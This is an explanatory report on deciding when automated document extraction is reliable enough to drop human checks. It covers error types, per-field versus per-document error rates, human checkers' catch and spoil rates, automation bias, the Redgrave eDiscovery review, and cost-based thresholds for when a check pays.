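# Deciding when automated document extraction is reliable enough to drop human checks

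## What it means to drop a human check

Document extraction software converts documents such as invoices, contracts and application forms into database entries. Until recently clerks did this work by hand, and people still usually check the software's results. In a human check, a person compares an extracted value with the document before anyone relies on it. Dropping the check means letting the value pass into the accounts, and from there perhaps into a bank transfer, without that comparison. Whether an organization can do this safely depends on the errors the software still makes and on how many of them a checker would have caught.

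### From page to database

Document extraction starts with a scan, a photograph or a digital file such as a PDF. In the older design, optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image into text, and a second model picks the wanted values out of that text. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can produce the values directly from the page. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *OCR or Not?* that most mature industry systems still work in two stages. The models they tested misread more characters when given only images, but confused the meaning of fields less often, probably because the images preserved the page layout. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the distinction between misread characters and confused fields is still useful.

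Either way, the software needs a schema, which is a list of the fields to fill. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the extraction company LlamaIndex, describes a schema in which each field has a name, a type (such as a number or a date) and a plain-language description of what belongs in it. The same invoice schema works for every supplier, however different their invoices look. If a document has no value for a field, the software must return null, which marks the value as missing. A program then loads the filled list into a database. Some systems also return the page and the box on it where each value appears, so that a checker can go straight to it.

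Errors in an early step carry over into later ones. Schubert and Bießmann (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, tested the whole chain on 100 real transcripts from applicants to a German master's programme, a use that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of extracted items that were correct) with recall (the share of the required items that the system extracted). When the language model stayed the same, the results still varied widely depending on the OCR engine. The best engine, which preserved table rows and cells, led to an F1 of 0.51, and most other pairings of OCR engine and language model did far worse. No vision-language model beat 0.51 either. All of these were freely available models that had not been trained for the task.

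### Where people check

An organization can have people check every field, only the flagged fields, or a random sample. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has offered the last two for years. According to AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract*, a form can go to a reviewer when an expected field is missing, when a field's confidence score (a number meant to show how likely the value is to be correct) falls in a chosen range, or when the form is randomly selected. That review service has taken no new customers since July 2026, according to AWS's *HumanLoopConfig*, but a newer Amazon pipeline also sends doubtful cases to people. AWS's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review* suggests starting with a threshold of 0.8. A document with any field below the threshold waits for a reviewer, who sees the page image beside the editable values. The same guide advises spot-checking finished reviews.

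Microsoft (2026) describes a similar choice in its product, where confidence scores help determine whether an application accepts a value automatically, sends it to a person or validates it further. The industry calls the first route straight-through processing.

Dropping a human check is therefore a matter of degree. A company could have a person check every bank account number, check invoice totals only when the software flags them, and look at one address in fifty. It could also drop the check for its twenty largest suppliers and keep it for everyone else. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026), an independent researcher, proposes four tiers of deployment. In the first, the system runs only as a test. In the second, a person verifies designated critical fields before anyone uses them. In the third, restricted automation, the software's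 output goes through unchecked for low-risk fields or document types chosen in advance. The fourth is production automation within a stated scope, though Lonkar still wants people to label a fresh batch of documents periodically, because there is no other way to measure the current error rate.

### Extraction and relevance

Pulling the renewal date out of a supply contract is extraction, and a second reader can point to the date on the page. Deciding whether an email bears on a disputed sale, so that one side in a lawsuit must hand it to the other, is classification by relevance. This requires judging the whole email in light of the dispute, with no answer on the page to point to, and two competent lawyers may disagree.

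The two tasks also go wrong differently. If only one email in a hundred is relevant, a system that marks every email irrelevant is right 99% of the time but useless, which is why lawyers ask about recall before accuracy. Some extraction fields, though, are effectively small classification tasks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn against making much of near-perfect scores on the bank-name field in an experiment on bank checks, since the test contained only three banks.

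### What counts as an error

An extracted value can be wrong in several ways, and *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of most of them. A model returned a tax amount of 4.32 where the page had 2.32. For an address field, a model took a nearby line that was not the address. Another put the net total in the field for the gross total. One model invented an address that appeared nowhere on the page.

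The remaining type of error is omission, where the page holds a value and the system returns none. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench* (a benchmark from the company Contextual AI, unrelated to the other one of that name), insist on scoring omission and invention separately, because an invented value puts false information into the records while an omission loses true information. An omission can at least leave a visible gap, and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, calls a silently wrong extraction more dangerous than a visibly absent one.

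The mix of error types varies with the documents, but misreading need not be the main problem. *Demystifying Funding* (2026), a project that assembled data on UK funding, classified all 60 errors made by its best extraction set-up, which was 87.7% accurate. In 47 of them, the system filled in a field that should have been empty, so a checker looking for misread digits would have been looking for the wrong kind of error. Thirty of those values were invented and 17 belonged to another field, such as a scheme's total budget given as the maximum award. Only nine errors were values that differed from the human annotation, often through rounding, and only four were omissions.

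Elsewhere, most errors are omissions, especially in long lists. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a commercial model, fell from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on documents of more than fifty. A typical cause in commercial models was stopping before the end of the list. LlamaIndex sells a product that ranks first in its own benchmark, so the comparison between vendors deserves some suspicion, but the failure itself is familiar. Records can be incomplete even when every value on the pages the model reached is correct.

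The number of errors also depends on what counts as a match. Ji and colleagues standardize the format, then treat any remaining difference in characters as an error. Ferguson and colleagues set a rule for each field: an identifier must match exactly, an amount may differ by a small margin, and "ABC Corp" counts as a match for "ABC Corporation". Schubert and Bießmann score whole table rows, so one wrong grade makes the course name, subject and credits count as wrong too, and their 0.51 is harsher than a field-by-field score would have been. They also chose some of the correct answers by convention, using the first value in the row when a transcript had several columns of credits and no clear total.

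Lonkar also distinguishes extraction errors from errors in the source, which matters for invoices. If a supplier adds up a bill wrongly, software that copies the wrong total exactly has not made an extraction error.

### Why the unit matters

An error rate means little unless readers know whether it counts fields or documents. Suppose a system extracts 99% of fields correctly and each document has ten fields. If errors are independent across fields, the chance that a document has no errors is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so about 9.6% of documents contain at least one. The share with errors rises quickly as fields are added. Ferguson and colleagues use a schema with 369 fields for US company filings, and at 99% accuracy per field, only about 2.5% of those filings would have no errors.

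The assumption that field errors are independent is usually wrong, because a faint scan or an unfamiliar layout tends to spoil several fields at once. For the same field error rate, fewer documents contain an error when errors cluster in this way. With ten fields per document and a 1% field error rate, the share of documents with an error can be anywhere from 1%, if every faulty document has all ten fields wrong, to 10%, if no document has more than one error.

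Suppose a company receives 100,000 invoices a year and extracts ten fields from each, and its software gets 4% of the fields wrong. That is 40,000 wrong values in a million. If the errors are independent, about 33,500 invoices contain at least one. Suppose instead that 90,000 of the invoices have familiar layouts, with 1% of fields wrong, and the other 10,000 are awkward, with 31% wrong. The average is still 4%, but only about 18,400 invoices contain an error, and 31,000 of the 40,000 wrong values are in a tenth of the invoices. In this second case, the company is much better placed to drop most of its checks, provided it can tell which invoices are awkward.

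The 4% is an assumption, and real rates vary widely. Kumar contrasts a set of scanned receipts, which had a failure rate of 4%, with a set of real business invoices containing 55 kinds of field, where GPT-4o (a model from 2024) failed on about 26% of fields.

Published field scores seldom show what share of documents a system gets fully right. Patel and colleagues tested eleven systems on 750 synthetic bank checks with four fields: payee, amount, date and bank. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.928 but got all four fields right on only 41.7% of the checks. That F1 can't be the share of correct fields, because if 92.8% of the fields had been right, at least 71% of the checks would have been fully right, however the errors were distributed. Commercial models tended to return every date-like string on the check, and the scoring counted the surplus dates against precision while recall stayed near perfect.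 On the date field, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of about 1, which still gives an F1 of 0.79. The best system, a small open model that the team had trained on about 3,000 similar checks, had an F1 of 0.985 and got 88.9% of checks fully right. Anyone who buys such software should ask what share of documents it gets fully right.

A company should measure accuracy by document if one wrong field can stop or misdirect a payment, and by field if the values feed a search index, where each is used independently. Lonkar asks evaluators to state whether they are averaging over documents or fields, since a field-by-field average gives long documents more influence than short ones.

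### Why errors differ in weight

A misspelt street on a supplier's record may lead to a returned letter, but one wrong digit in the supplier's account number may send the payment to a stranger. The character error rate, the traditional measure for OCR, scores these mistakes the same because it only counts wrong characters. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built around financial facts because standard OCR scores don't reflect errors that matter a great deal in finance.

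Lonkar proposes a scoring scheme in which the organization assigns each field to one of five classes before any test. C0 is cosmetic, C1 covers descriptive details of low impact, C2 is operationally relevant, C3 is financially material or critical to identity, and C4 is critical for safety, compliance or law. The class depends on how the field is used, so a date may be C2 in a search index and C4 where it sets a filing deadline. The critical-error rate is the share of critical fields that are wrong. Missing values count as wrong, as do extra values, values attached to the wrong company or account, and values with no support on the page. A right number with the wrong sign also counts as wrong, as in Lonkar's example of a payroll debit of 480,000 that the software records as a positive amount.

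Giving critical fields more weight in an average isn't enough, because good results on other fields can still offset bad results on the critical ones. Suppose that the account number carries a tenth of the total weight. System A gets every account number wrong and everything else right, and scores 0.90. System B gets 85% of every field right and scores 0.85. System A scores higher, but every payment based on its output would have the wrong account number. Lonkar proves that such a pair of systems can be constructed for any weighted average of two or more components with positive weights. He therefore requires a system to meet a minimum average and, separately, to keep its error rate on each kind of critical field below a ceiling set for that kind. The error rate compared with the ceiling should be an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest rate that is plausible given the test results,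 rather than the rate observed in the test.

The argument against plain averages is arithmetic, so it holds for any data. The rest of the scheme is untested. Lonkar reports no measurements, and he lists as an open question whether scores weighted by severity predict the later cost of corrections better than character error rates do. The organization that wants to automate also sets the ceilings and classes. A firm in a hurry can put the account number in C2, and the only safeguard is the rule that everyone must fix the classes before seeing the results.

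A simple program can catch some of the serious errors. Subtotal plus tax should equal the total, and an opening balance plus the month's transactions should equal the closing balance, so checking these sums often reveals a misread amount. An account number isn't part of any such sum, so arithmetic can't catch a misread one. In the running example, if the errors are spread evenly over the ten fields and one of those fields is the account number, 4,000 invoices a year will have the wrong account number.

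### The argument for dropping a check

The case for letting values through unchecked has five premises.

1. **The organization knows the error rate.** It has measured the rate on its own documents, in the unit that matters, with critical fields counted apart. The measurement needs an answer key, meaning human judgements to score the software against, and the people who make answer keys err as well.
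2. **The rate is below what the organization can tolerate.** This is a question of costs, and the answer for an account number will differ from the answer for a street.
3. **The check adds too little.** A person who looks at 40,000 wrong values does not correct 40,000. What the company loses by dropping the check is only the part that the person would have caught, less the correct values that the person would have spoiled.
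4. **The organization can tell the safe cases apart.** Something, whether a confidence score, a supplier's name or the type of field, must separate the invoices with 1% of fields wrong from those with 31%.
5. **Future documents resemble the tested ones.** A new supplier, a redesigned form or an update to the model can undo a measurement that was sound when the company made it.

If all five premises hold, a company can drop the check for the cases they cover. A company doesn't need the fourth premise if its error rate is tolerable across all cases. If it wants to drop the check for only some cases, most of the argument depends on that premise. Premises two and three are linked, because a higher error rate is tolerable when the checker catches few errors.

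## What human checkers catch and what they get wrong

Two rates describe how well a human check works. The catch rate is the share of wrong values that the checker finds and corrects. The spoil rate is the share of correct values that the checker turns into wrong ones, by mistyping a digit, say, or by overruling a total that was right. If the software gets a share *e* of the fields wrong, the catch rate is *c* and the spoil rate is *s*, then the share of fields still wrong after the check is

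*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*

Anyone who treats a human check as the gold standard assumes that *c* is 1 and *s* is 0. Suppose the company with a million fields a year, 40,000 of them wrong, has checkers with a catch rate (*c*) of 80% and a spoil rate (*s*) of 0.2%. They correct 32,000 wrong values and introduce 1,920 new ones, which leaves 9,920 wrong. Without the check, the company would have 30,080 more wrong values. Both rates are assumptions, and most of the evidence for choosing them comes from outside accounts departments.

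### Copying and interpreting

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from 84 papers published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed values from a structured form, 0.29% were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.24% to 0.35%). Double entry, in which two people type the same form independently and a third settles any differences, had an error rate of 0.14% (0.08% to 0.20%). Medical record abstraction, in which a person reads a patient's notes and picks out the values a study needs, had an error rate of 6.57% (5.51% to 7.72%), and individual studies ranged from 0.7% to almost 28%.

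Abstraction was more than twenty times as error-prone as typing, presumably because the abstractor has to find the value and decide whether it is the right one, while the typist only copies it. Extracting an invoice total is mostly copying. A contract's renewal date may depend on a notice clause three pages away, so finding and checking it are both closer to abstraction. Abstracting results from journal articles may be harder still. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, a 2016 trial protocol, cites an estimated error rate of about 30% for one person working alone, though this counts even small discrepancies as errors.

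The ranking of these methods is more trustworthy than their exact error rates. Most of the papers that Garza and colleagues pooled mention an error rate in passing, with no comparison group. Differences in how errors are counted can alone change a rate by a factor of two or more, and teams with low error rates are probably more likely to publish them. Rates also vary widely between offices doing the same job. Across four sites, *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* gives error rates from about 0.015% of values at the best site to 2.12% at the worst. At the worst site, clerks entered nearly 700 values per participant, yet only 44% of participants had an error in their records. If the errors had been independent, almost every participant would have had at least one, so human errors cluster, as software errors do.

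All of these figures describe people producing values. For people inspecting existing values, Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% from other fields. If all those errors were misses, inspectors would catch between 70% and 84% of wrong values. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, from 2020, rates double entry as far better than visual checking at reducing errors, whatever the clerk's skill. In double entry, the second person types the values without seeing what the first one typed, and a program can find the differences. People checking extracted data usually have the software's answer on the screen already. For a few critical fields, such as account numbers, a company could use a form of double entry, with a person typing the number from the page without seeing the software's version.

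### Checking a value that is already on the screen

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that closely resembles a document check. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by an AI but actually chosen by hand, and asked whether the figure was right. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong cell, such as the figure for another year, but only 31% of errors that broke a definition printed at the bottom of the screen. They also rejected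 a correct figure from BlackBerry's report 79% of the time, because recognizing it as correct required knowing how companies account for purchased electricity.

The workers were good at spotting wrong digits but poor at spotting wrong meanings. This makes them poorly suited to checking a system like the one in *Demystifying Funding*, where most errors were values in fields that should have been empty.

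Half of the workers had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was no worse. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the rejected ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, but workers who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did. A team that has just championed an extraction system may therefore be the wrong team to check its output. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate the effect of automation bias from the difficulty of the tables.

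Help from the software can lower the share of errors that checkers catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved passages, and a third had an AI-written explanation. The rejection rates below are derived from their published accuracy and acceptance figures.

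| What the checker saw | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three retrieved passages | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| An AI's explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 |

The researchers had instructed the explaining model to justify each answer, so it often argued for wrong ones. People who read its explanations let more than half of the errors through and were as confident in their judgements as everyone else. The kind of help affected accuracy mainly for lists and summaries, and made little difference for short answers such as a location. An invoice reviewer who sees the relevant part of the page highlighted is in roughly the same position as the group given passages, which is reassuring, but a product that also explains why the value is right may do harm. The participants only judged answers, so the share of correct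 answers they rejected overstates the spoil rate. A clerk who rejects a correct total has to look for the right one, and will often find that the original was correct.

Members of the public paid to take part in an experiment have little reason to care about the data, so results like these may exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In those four, experts did tasks that matched their own work, and the effect was much weaker in those of the nine that met the same conditions. But experts can show this bias too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample. They switched to the AI's view 67 times, giving up a wrong judgement in 29 cases and a right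 one in 38.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines cases that a system passes to people because its confidence is low. The model was wrong on 76 of 122 such items, and when people saw its output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. The items were not document fields, but extraction software creates the same situation when it shows its low-confidence guess in an editable box.

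The best evidence from professionals at work comes from medical reviews. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of extracting 9,341 data items from 63 studies. When a language model extracted the data and a person verified it, 91.0% of items were correct, compared with 89.0% when people did all the work. Major error rates were similar, at 2.5% and 2.7%, and the AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed items were the most common error in both methods, which fits a general weakness of checking, since a list of extracted values doesn't show the checker what is missing. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably leave the verifier fewer errors. Because people took part in both methods, the comparison can't isolate what the verifier added.

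### The Redgrave review

A human check can do much more damage when reviewers sort documents by relevance. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a working paper that compared two ways of finding the relevant documents in a lawsuit, using 45,004 documents from the public archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. A document was relevant only if it bore on whether the company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

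One process used Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool that labels documents according to written instructions. It took 18 hours of lawyers' time, according to *Results Are In*, a summary that Keeling, the paper's first author, wrote for the vendor's website. The other process used active learning, in which a model learns from reviewers' decisions which documents to show them next. It took 24 people 1,123 hours. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results, and marked 73 as relevant. The AI tool had found 87.7% of those 73, and the active-learning process had found 64.4%.

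In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and argued that these figures describe different tasks. In the active-learning process, a document counted as found only if junior contract lawyers also marked it relevant, but the AI tool's output had no such filter. They therefore calculated the results for both tools with and without the lawyers' decisions.

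| Process | Recall (95% interval) | Precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool, no human check | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) |
| AI tool, junior reviewers decide | 59.5% | no figure |
| Active learning, junior reviewers decide | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Active learning, no human check | 97.2% | no figure |

The junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert called relevant. If they make the final decision, recall can't rise much above 66%, however good the software is. The AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and the reviewers would have kept about two thirds of those, which gives a recall close to the 59.5% that Cormack and Grossman report. The active-learning process's 97.2% recall is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers worked through 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection, and a process that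 sends reviewers that much will miss little.

The human check must also have removed some irrelevant documents. Cormack and Grossman don't report the AI tool's precision after the check, but a minimum can be worked out from their other figures. The junior reviewers marked roughly 123 of the 1,000 sampled documents as relevant, and the expert disagreed about 75 of them. Even if the AI tool had also marked all 75 as relevant, its precision after the check would be about 37%, up from 28.6%. So the human check lowered recall by 28 points and raised precision by at least 8. A party worried about handing over irrelevant or sensitive material might accept that, but the check did not protect against missed documents.

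Cormack and Grossman list several limits. The test covered one lawsuit, one team of reviewers and one attempt at writing the AI's instructions, which Redgrave has not published. The 45,004 documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million, and results may differ on an obscure case because the opioid litigation is so well known. With only 73 relevant documents in the sample, the intervals are wide. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Redgrave's summary appears on the vendor's website, and Cormack and Grossman devised the rival methods that perform well in their reanalysis. Their arithmetic on the human filter, which doesn't depend on those methods, is the more persuasive part of their argument.

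The study shows that the junior reviewers disagreed with one expert, not that they were wrong, and the expert was not entirely consistent himself. Redgrave gave him the AI's reasoning on 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the tool had marked relevant. He changed 10 of them to relevant and, according to Cameron's critique *Gen AI TAR*, in a legal technology publication, moved six more to borderline. Cameron concludes that the expert's original reading had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. That reading may have been worse, since nobody tested whether the AI's reasoning would also change his mind about documents he had marked relevant. Because no second expert checked his decisions, the study can't show whether the AI corrected him or merely persuaded him.

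The human team's quality check also failed. It sampled the documents that the process had set aside and estimated recall at 100%, while the random sample gave an estimate of 64%. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly marked a relevant document as irrelevant, the document left the set to be handed over and went back into the model as training data, which the standard check didn't cover. A company that samples only the invoices its software accepted, and never those its clerks corrected, would miss its clerks' mistakes in the same way.

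### How far reviewers agree

The gap between the expert and the junior reviewers is typical. Researchers measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents both reviewers mark relevant divided by the number at least one of them marks relevant. If two reviewers each mark 100 documents and share 50, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 0.33. For the expert and Redgrave's junior reviewers, it was 0.322. Cormack and Grossman collect older figures for professional reviewers that range from 0.158, for two reviews of the same documents in a US Justice Department inquiry, to 0.350, for retired analysts. When one state archivist judged the same documents at different times, the overlap between his own judgments was 0.602 to 0.806.

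An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to an F1 of 0.52, and 0.602 to an F1 of 0.75. The archivist, scored against his own earlier judgements, would have received a score that is mediocre for software on at least one of his tasks. Scores measured against a single reviewer's answer key therefore have a ceiling well below 1, and the key may not be able to measure further improvement in a system close to that ceiling. Some of the disagreement seems to be random. One of Cormack and Grossman's models, trained on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' decisions, overlapped with the expert slightly more than those reviewers did (0.361 against 0.322), which would be expected if their random mistakes partly cancelled out in training. But there were only 73 relevant documents, so the difference could be chance.

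Checkers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In a 1985 experiment, David Blair and M. E. Maron studied lawyers who used full-text search on about 40,000 documents for a large lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. That search technology is long obsolete, yet Redgrave's team made a similar misjudgement when its quality check produced a score of 100%.

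Extraction should produce less disagreement than relevance review, but still some. In Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, the results of the two methods matched on only 77.2% of items, even though each was about 90% accurate. An answer key for contract terms or medical data needs at least two independent readers and someone to settle their differences. For invoice totals, one careful reader and an arithmetic check may be enough.

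### Whether checks lose value as extraction improves

Once the software gets only 1% or 0.1% of fields wrong, one argument for dropping the check is that people miss rare errors, so a checker who sees one in a thousand fields will stop noticing them at all. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a version of this argument, but to show that verification can become more expensive as accuracy rises. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant goes up as AI gets more accurate.

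Research on visual search has firmly established that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites studies by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues going back to 2005, including one in which newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people who label data. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of items were targets. Combining several people's judgements usually reduces misses, but it didn't in that condition, because when each person misses more than half of the targets, a majority vote misses even more. A company that adds a second clerk to check the same screen may run into this problem.

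This may not carry over to invoices. In the labelling experiments, false alarms became less common as targets became rarer, so the spoil rate should fall along with the catch rate. Beck and colleagues found that workers who saw three correct figures at the start were no less likely to catch later errors, but a ten-table task is far too short to show how a month of nearly perfect invoices affects a clerk. Comparing an account number with the number on a page is also more mechanical than searching an X-ray image for a knife.

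A company can measure its own catch rate by planting wrong values in the queue and counting how many its checkers correct. The planted errors have to be about as rare as real ones, or the test will make the checkers more alert than usual. They need to include misplaced and invented values as well as wrong digits. The company has to remove any the checkers miss before the data reaches the accounts. To measure how often checkers spoil correct values, someone can compare a sample of the values they changed with the original documents.

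Even if the catch rate holds steady, checkers catch fewer errors as the software improves. The table below applies the assumed spoil rate of 0.2% to a million fields.

| Fields the software gets wrong | Wrong values without a check | Wrong after a check with an 80% catch rate | Wrong after a check with a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | 9,920 | 21,920 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3,980 | 6,980 |
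| 0.2% | 2,000 | 2,396 | 2,996 |

In the last row, the checkers make the data worse because they spoil more values than they fix. This happens whenever the software's error rate is below *s* / (*c* + *s*), which is about 0.25% with a catch rate of 80% and 0.4% with a catch rate of 50%. If checkers spoil only one correct value in 10,000, this threshold falls to about 0.01%, and the check improves the data at any error rate a company is likely to see.

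The rarity of errors is therefore a weaker reason to drop human checks than it first appears. When software is very accurate, checking removes few errors for the labour it takes, and careless checking can do more harm than good. But each remaining error is as costly as before, and a tired checker is less likely to find it. Suppose the software misreads 0.1% of account numbers, which puts 100 payments at risk on 100,000 invoices a year. Checkers who catch 50% of these errors would save 50 payments, but if they could overwrite numbers freely and spoiled 0.2% of the correct ones, they would also create about 200 new errors. Letting checkers only flag a number, and having a second person retype it from the invoice, would remove most of that harm. Whether saving 50 payments justifies reading 100,000 account numbers then depends on what each payment and each reading costs.

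## How to set a tolerable error rate

If a company pays $0.20 to check each of 100,000 account numbers and the checks prevent 50 misdirected payments, it spends $400 for each one prevented. The checks are worth making if a misdirected payment costs more than $400. The tolerable error rate is the error probability at which a check costs as much as it saves on average. Checking a field that is less likely to be wrong than that loses money.

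### From Chow's rule to a cost rule

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition systems that can either answer or reject a case. A wrong answer has a cost, and so does a rejection, because someone else then has to handle the case. If a wrong answer costs 1, the system should reject whenever its probability of error exceeds the cost of rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where the system should answer whenever it is more than 80% sure, regardless of whether it is 88% or 96% sure. Likewise, a company needs to know only whether a field's error probability is above or below the limit.

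Chow's rejection has one fixed cost. A human check would fit that description if the checker always ended up with the right value, since the only cost would then be the checker's time. Real checkers miss some errors and create others, so the rule needs the catch rate *c* and the spoil rate *s*. Let *e* be the probability that the field is wrong, *k* the cost of checking it and *L* the loss from a wrong value. Without a check, the expected loss is

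*e* × *L*

With a check, the company pays for the checker's time, for the errors the checker misses and for the correct values the checker spoils:

*k* + *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L* + (1 − *e*) × *s* × *L*

The check pays if this amount is smaller than *e* × *L*. Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves *e* × *c* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *e*) × *s* × *L*. Dividing by *L* and moving every term that contains *e* to the left gives *e* × (*c* + *s*) > *k*/*L* + *s*. So a check pays only if

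*e* > (*k*/*L* + *s*) / (*c* + *s*)

For a perfect checker (*c* = 1, *s* = 0), the limit is *k*/*L*, which is Chow's rule. If checking is free, the limit is *s* / (*c* + *s*), the break-even point from the previous section.

Suppose that in the running example a check costs $0.20, or about 24 seconds of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, and a wrong value costs $25 on average. Then *k*/*L* is 0.008. If checkers catch 80% of errors and spoil no correct values, the limit is 0.008 / 0.8, or 1%. If they also spoil one correct value in a thousand, the limit is 0.009 / 0.801, or about 1.12%.

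The tolerable error rate is higher when checkers miss more errors, because the company pays the same for each check but catches fewer errors. It is 1.6% if checkers catch 50% of errors and about 2.6% if they catch 31%, the share of definition errors that Beck and colleagues' online workers caught. This is a reason to drop a bad check, but a company should first see whether it can improve the check, since each error that gets through still costs $25.

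Lonkar derives a similar rule, which assumes that a checked field has a fixed probability of being wrong. Checking then pays if the software's error probability exceeds *k*/*L* plus that fixed probability. But the number of errors left after a check depends on how many there were before it. When the software gets 4% of fields wrong, checkers with an 80% catch rate leave 0.8% wrong. A company that put this 0.8% into Lonkar's formula would get a limit of 1.6% and stop checking fields with error probabilities between 1% and 1.6%, even though checking them still pays.

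### Separate limits for separate fields

The ten fields on an invoice can't all share one error limit, because their errors cost different amounts. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that can vary from case to case, and Lonkar draws the same conclusion from his own formula. The table uses assumed losses and a check that costs $0.20 and catches 80% of errors.

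| Field | Loss per error | Limit if checkers spoil nothing | Limit if they spoil 0.1% of correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street in an address | $1 | 25% | 25.1% |
| Invoice total | $25 | 1% | 1.12% |
| Account number | $500 | 0.05% | 0.17% |

If an error costs less than $0.25, a check costs more than it saves, even for a value that is certainly wrong, because a checker who catches 80% of errors saves less than $0.20 per check on average. For the most expensive errors in the table, the spoil rate matters more than the clerk's wage. A spoil rate of 0.1% keeps the tolerable error rate above about 0.125%, however large the loss from a wrong account number. For such fields, the company gains more from a procedure that stops checkers from overwriting correct numbers than from a cheaper check.

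### The yearly bill

The rule applies to one field at a time, but a manager will want the yearly total. If a system extracts a million fields a year and gets 40,000 wrong, and the checker introduces no new errors, three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Fields checked | Wrong values left | Cost of checks | Losses from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 40,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
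| Every field checked | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 70% accepted, 30% checked | 300,000 | 10,800 | $60,000 | $270,000 | $330,000 |

The last row assumes that the software can pick out 700,000 fields with an error rate of 0.5%. Those fields contain 3,500 wrong values, which cost $87,500. The other 300,000 fields contain the remaining 36,500 wrong values. Checking these fields costs $60,000, and the checkers miss 20% of the errors, or 7,300, which cost $182,500.

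The cheapest policy leaves 2,800 more wrong values than checking everything. Those errors cost $70,000, but the company saves $140,000 in checkers' time, a net saving of $70,000. With a spoil rate of 0.1%, checking everything costs about $424,000 and the cheapest policy about $337,000, so the net saving rises to about $87,000.

These savings are real only if skipping checks reduces the time clerks spend working. Much of the work in checking an invoice is opening it and finding the fields on the page. If a clerk has to open the invoice anyway to check the account number, skipping the street and the date saves a few seconds, not $0.20 for each field. *k* should include only the cost avoided by skipping a check, so accepting whole invoices saves more than accepting the same number of fields spread across all the invoices.

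### Average error and error at the cut-off

The 0.5% error rate in the example is an average over 700,000 accepted fields, and some of those fields may have error rates high enough to justify checking. Suppose 650,000 of them have an error rate of 0.1% and the other 50,000 a rate of 5.7%. Together they contain 650 + 2,850 = 3,500 wrong values, which is 0.5% of the total, but the 50,000 are far above the 1% limit. Checking them would cost $10,000 and catch 2,280 errors that would have cost $57,000, so the yearly cost would fall from $330,000 to $283,000.

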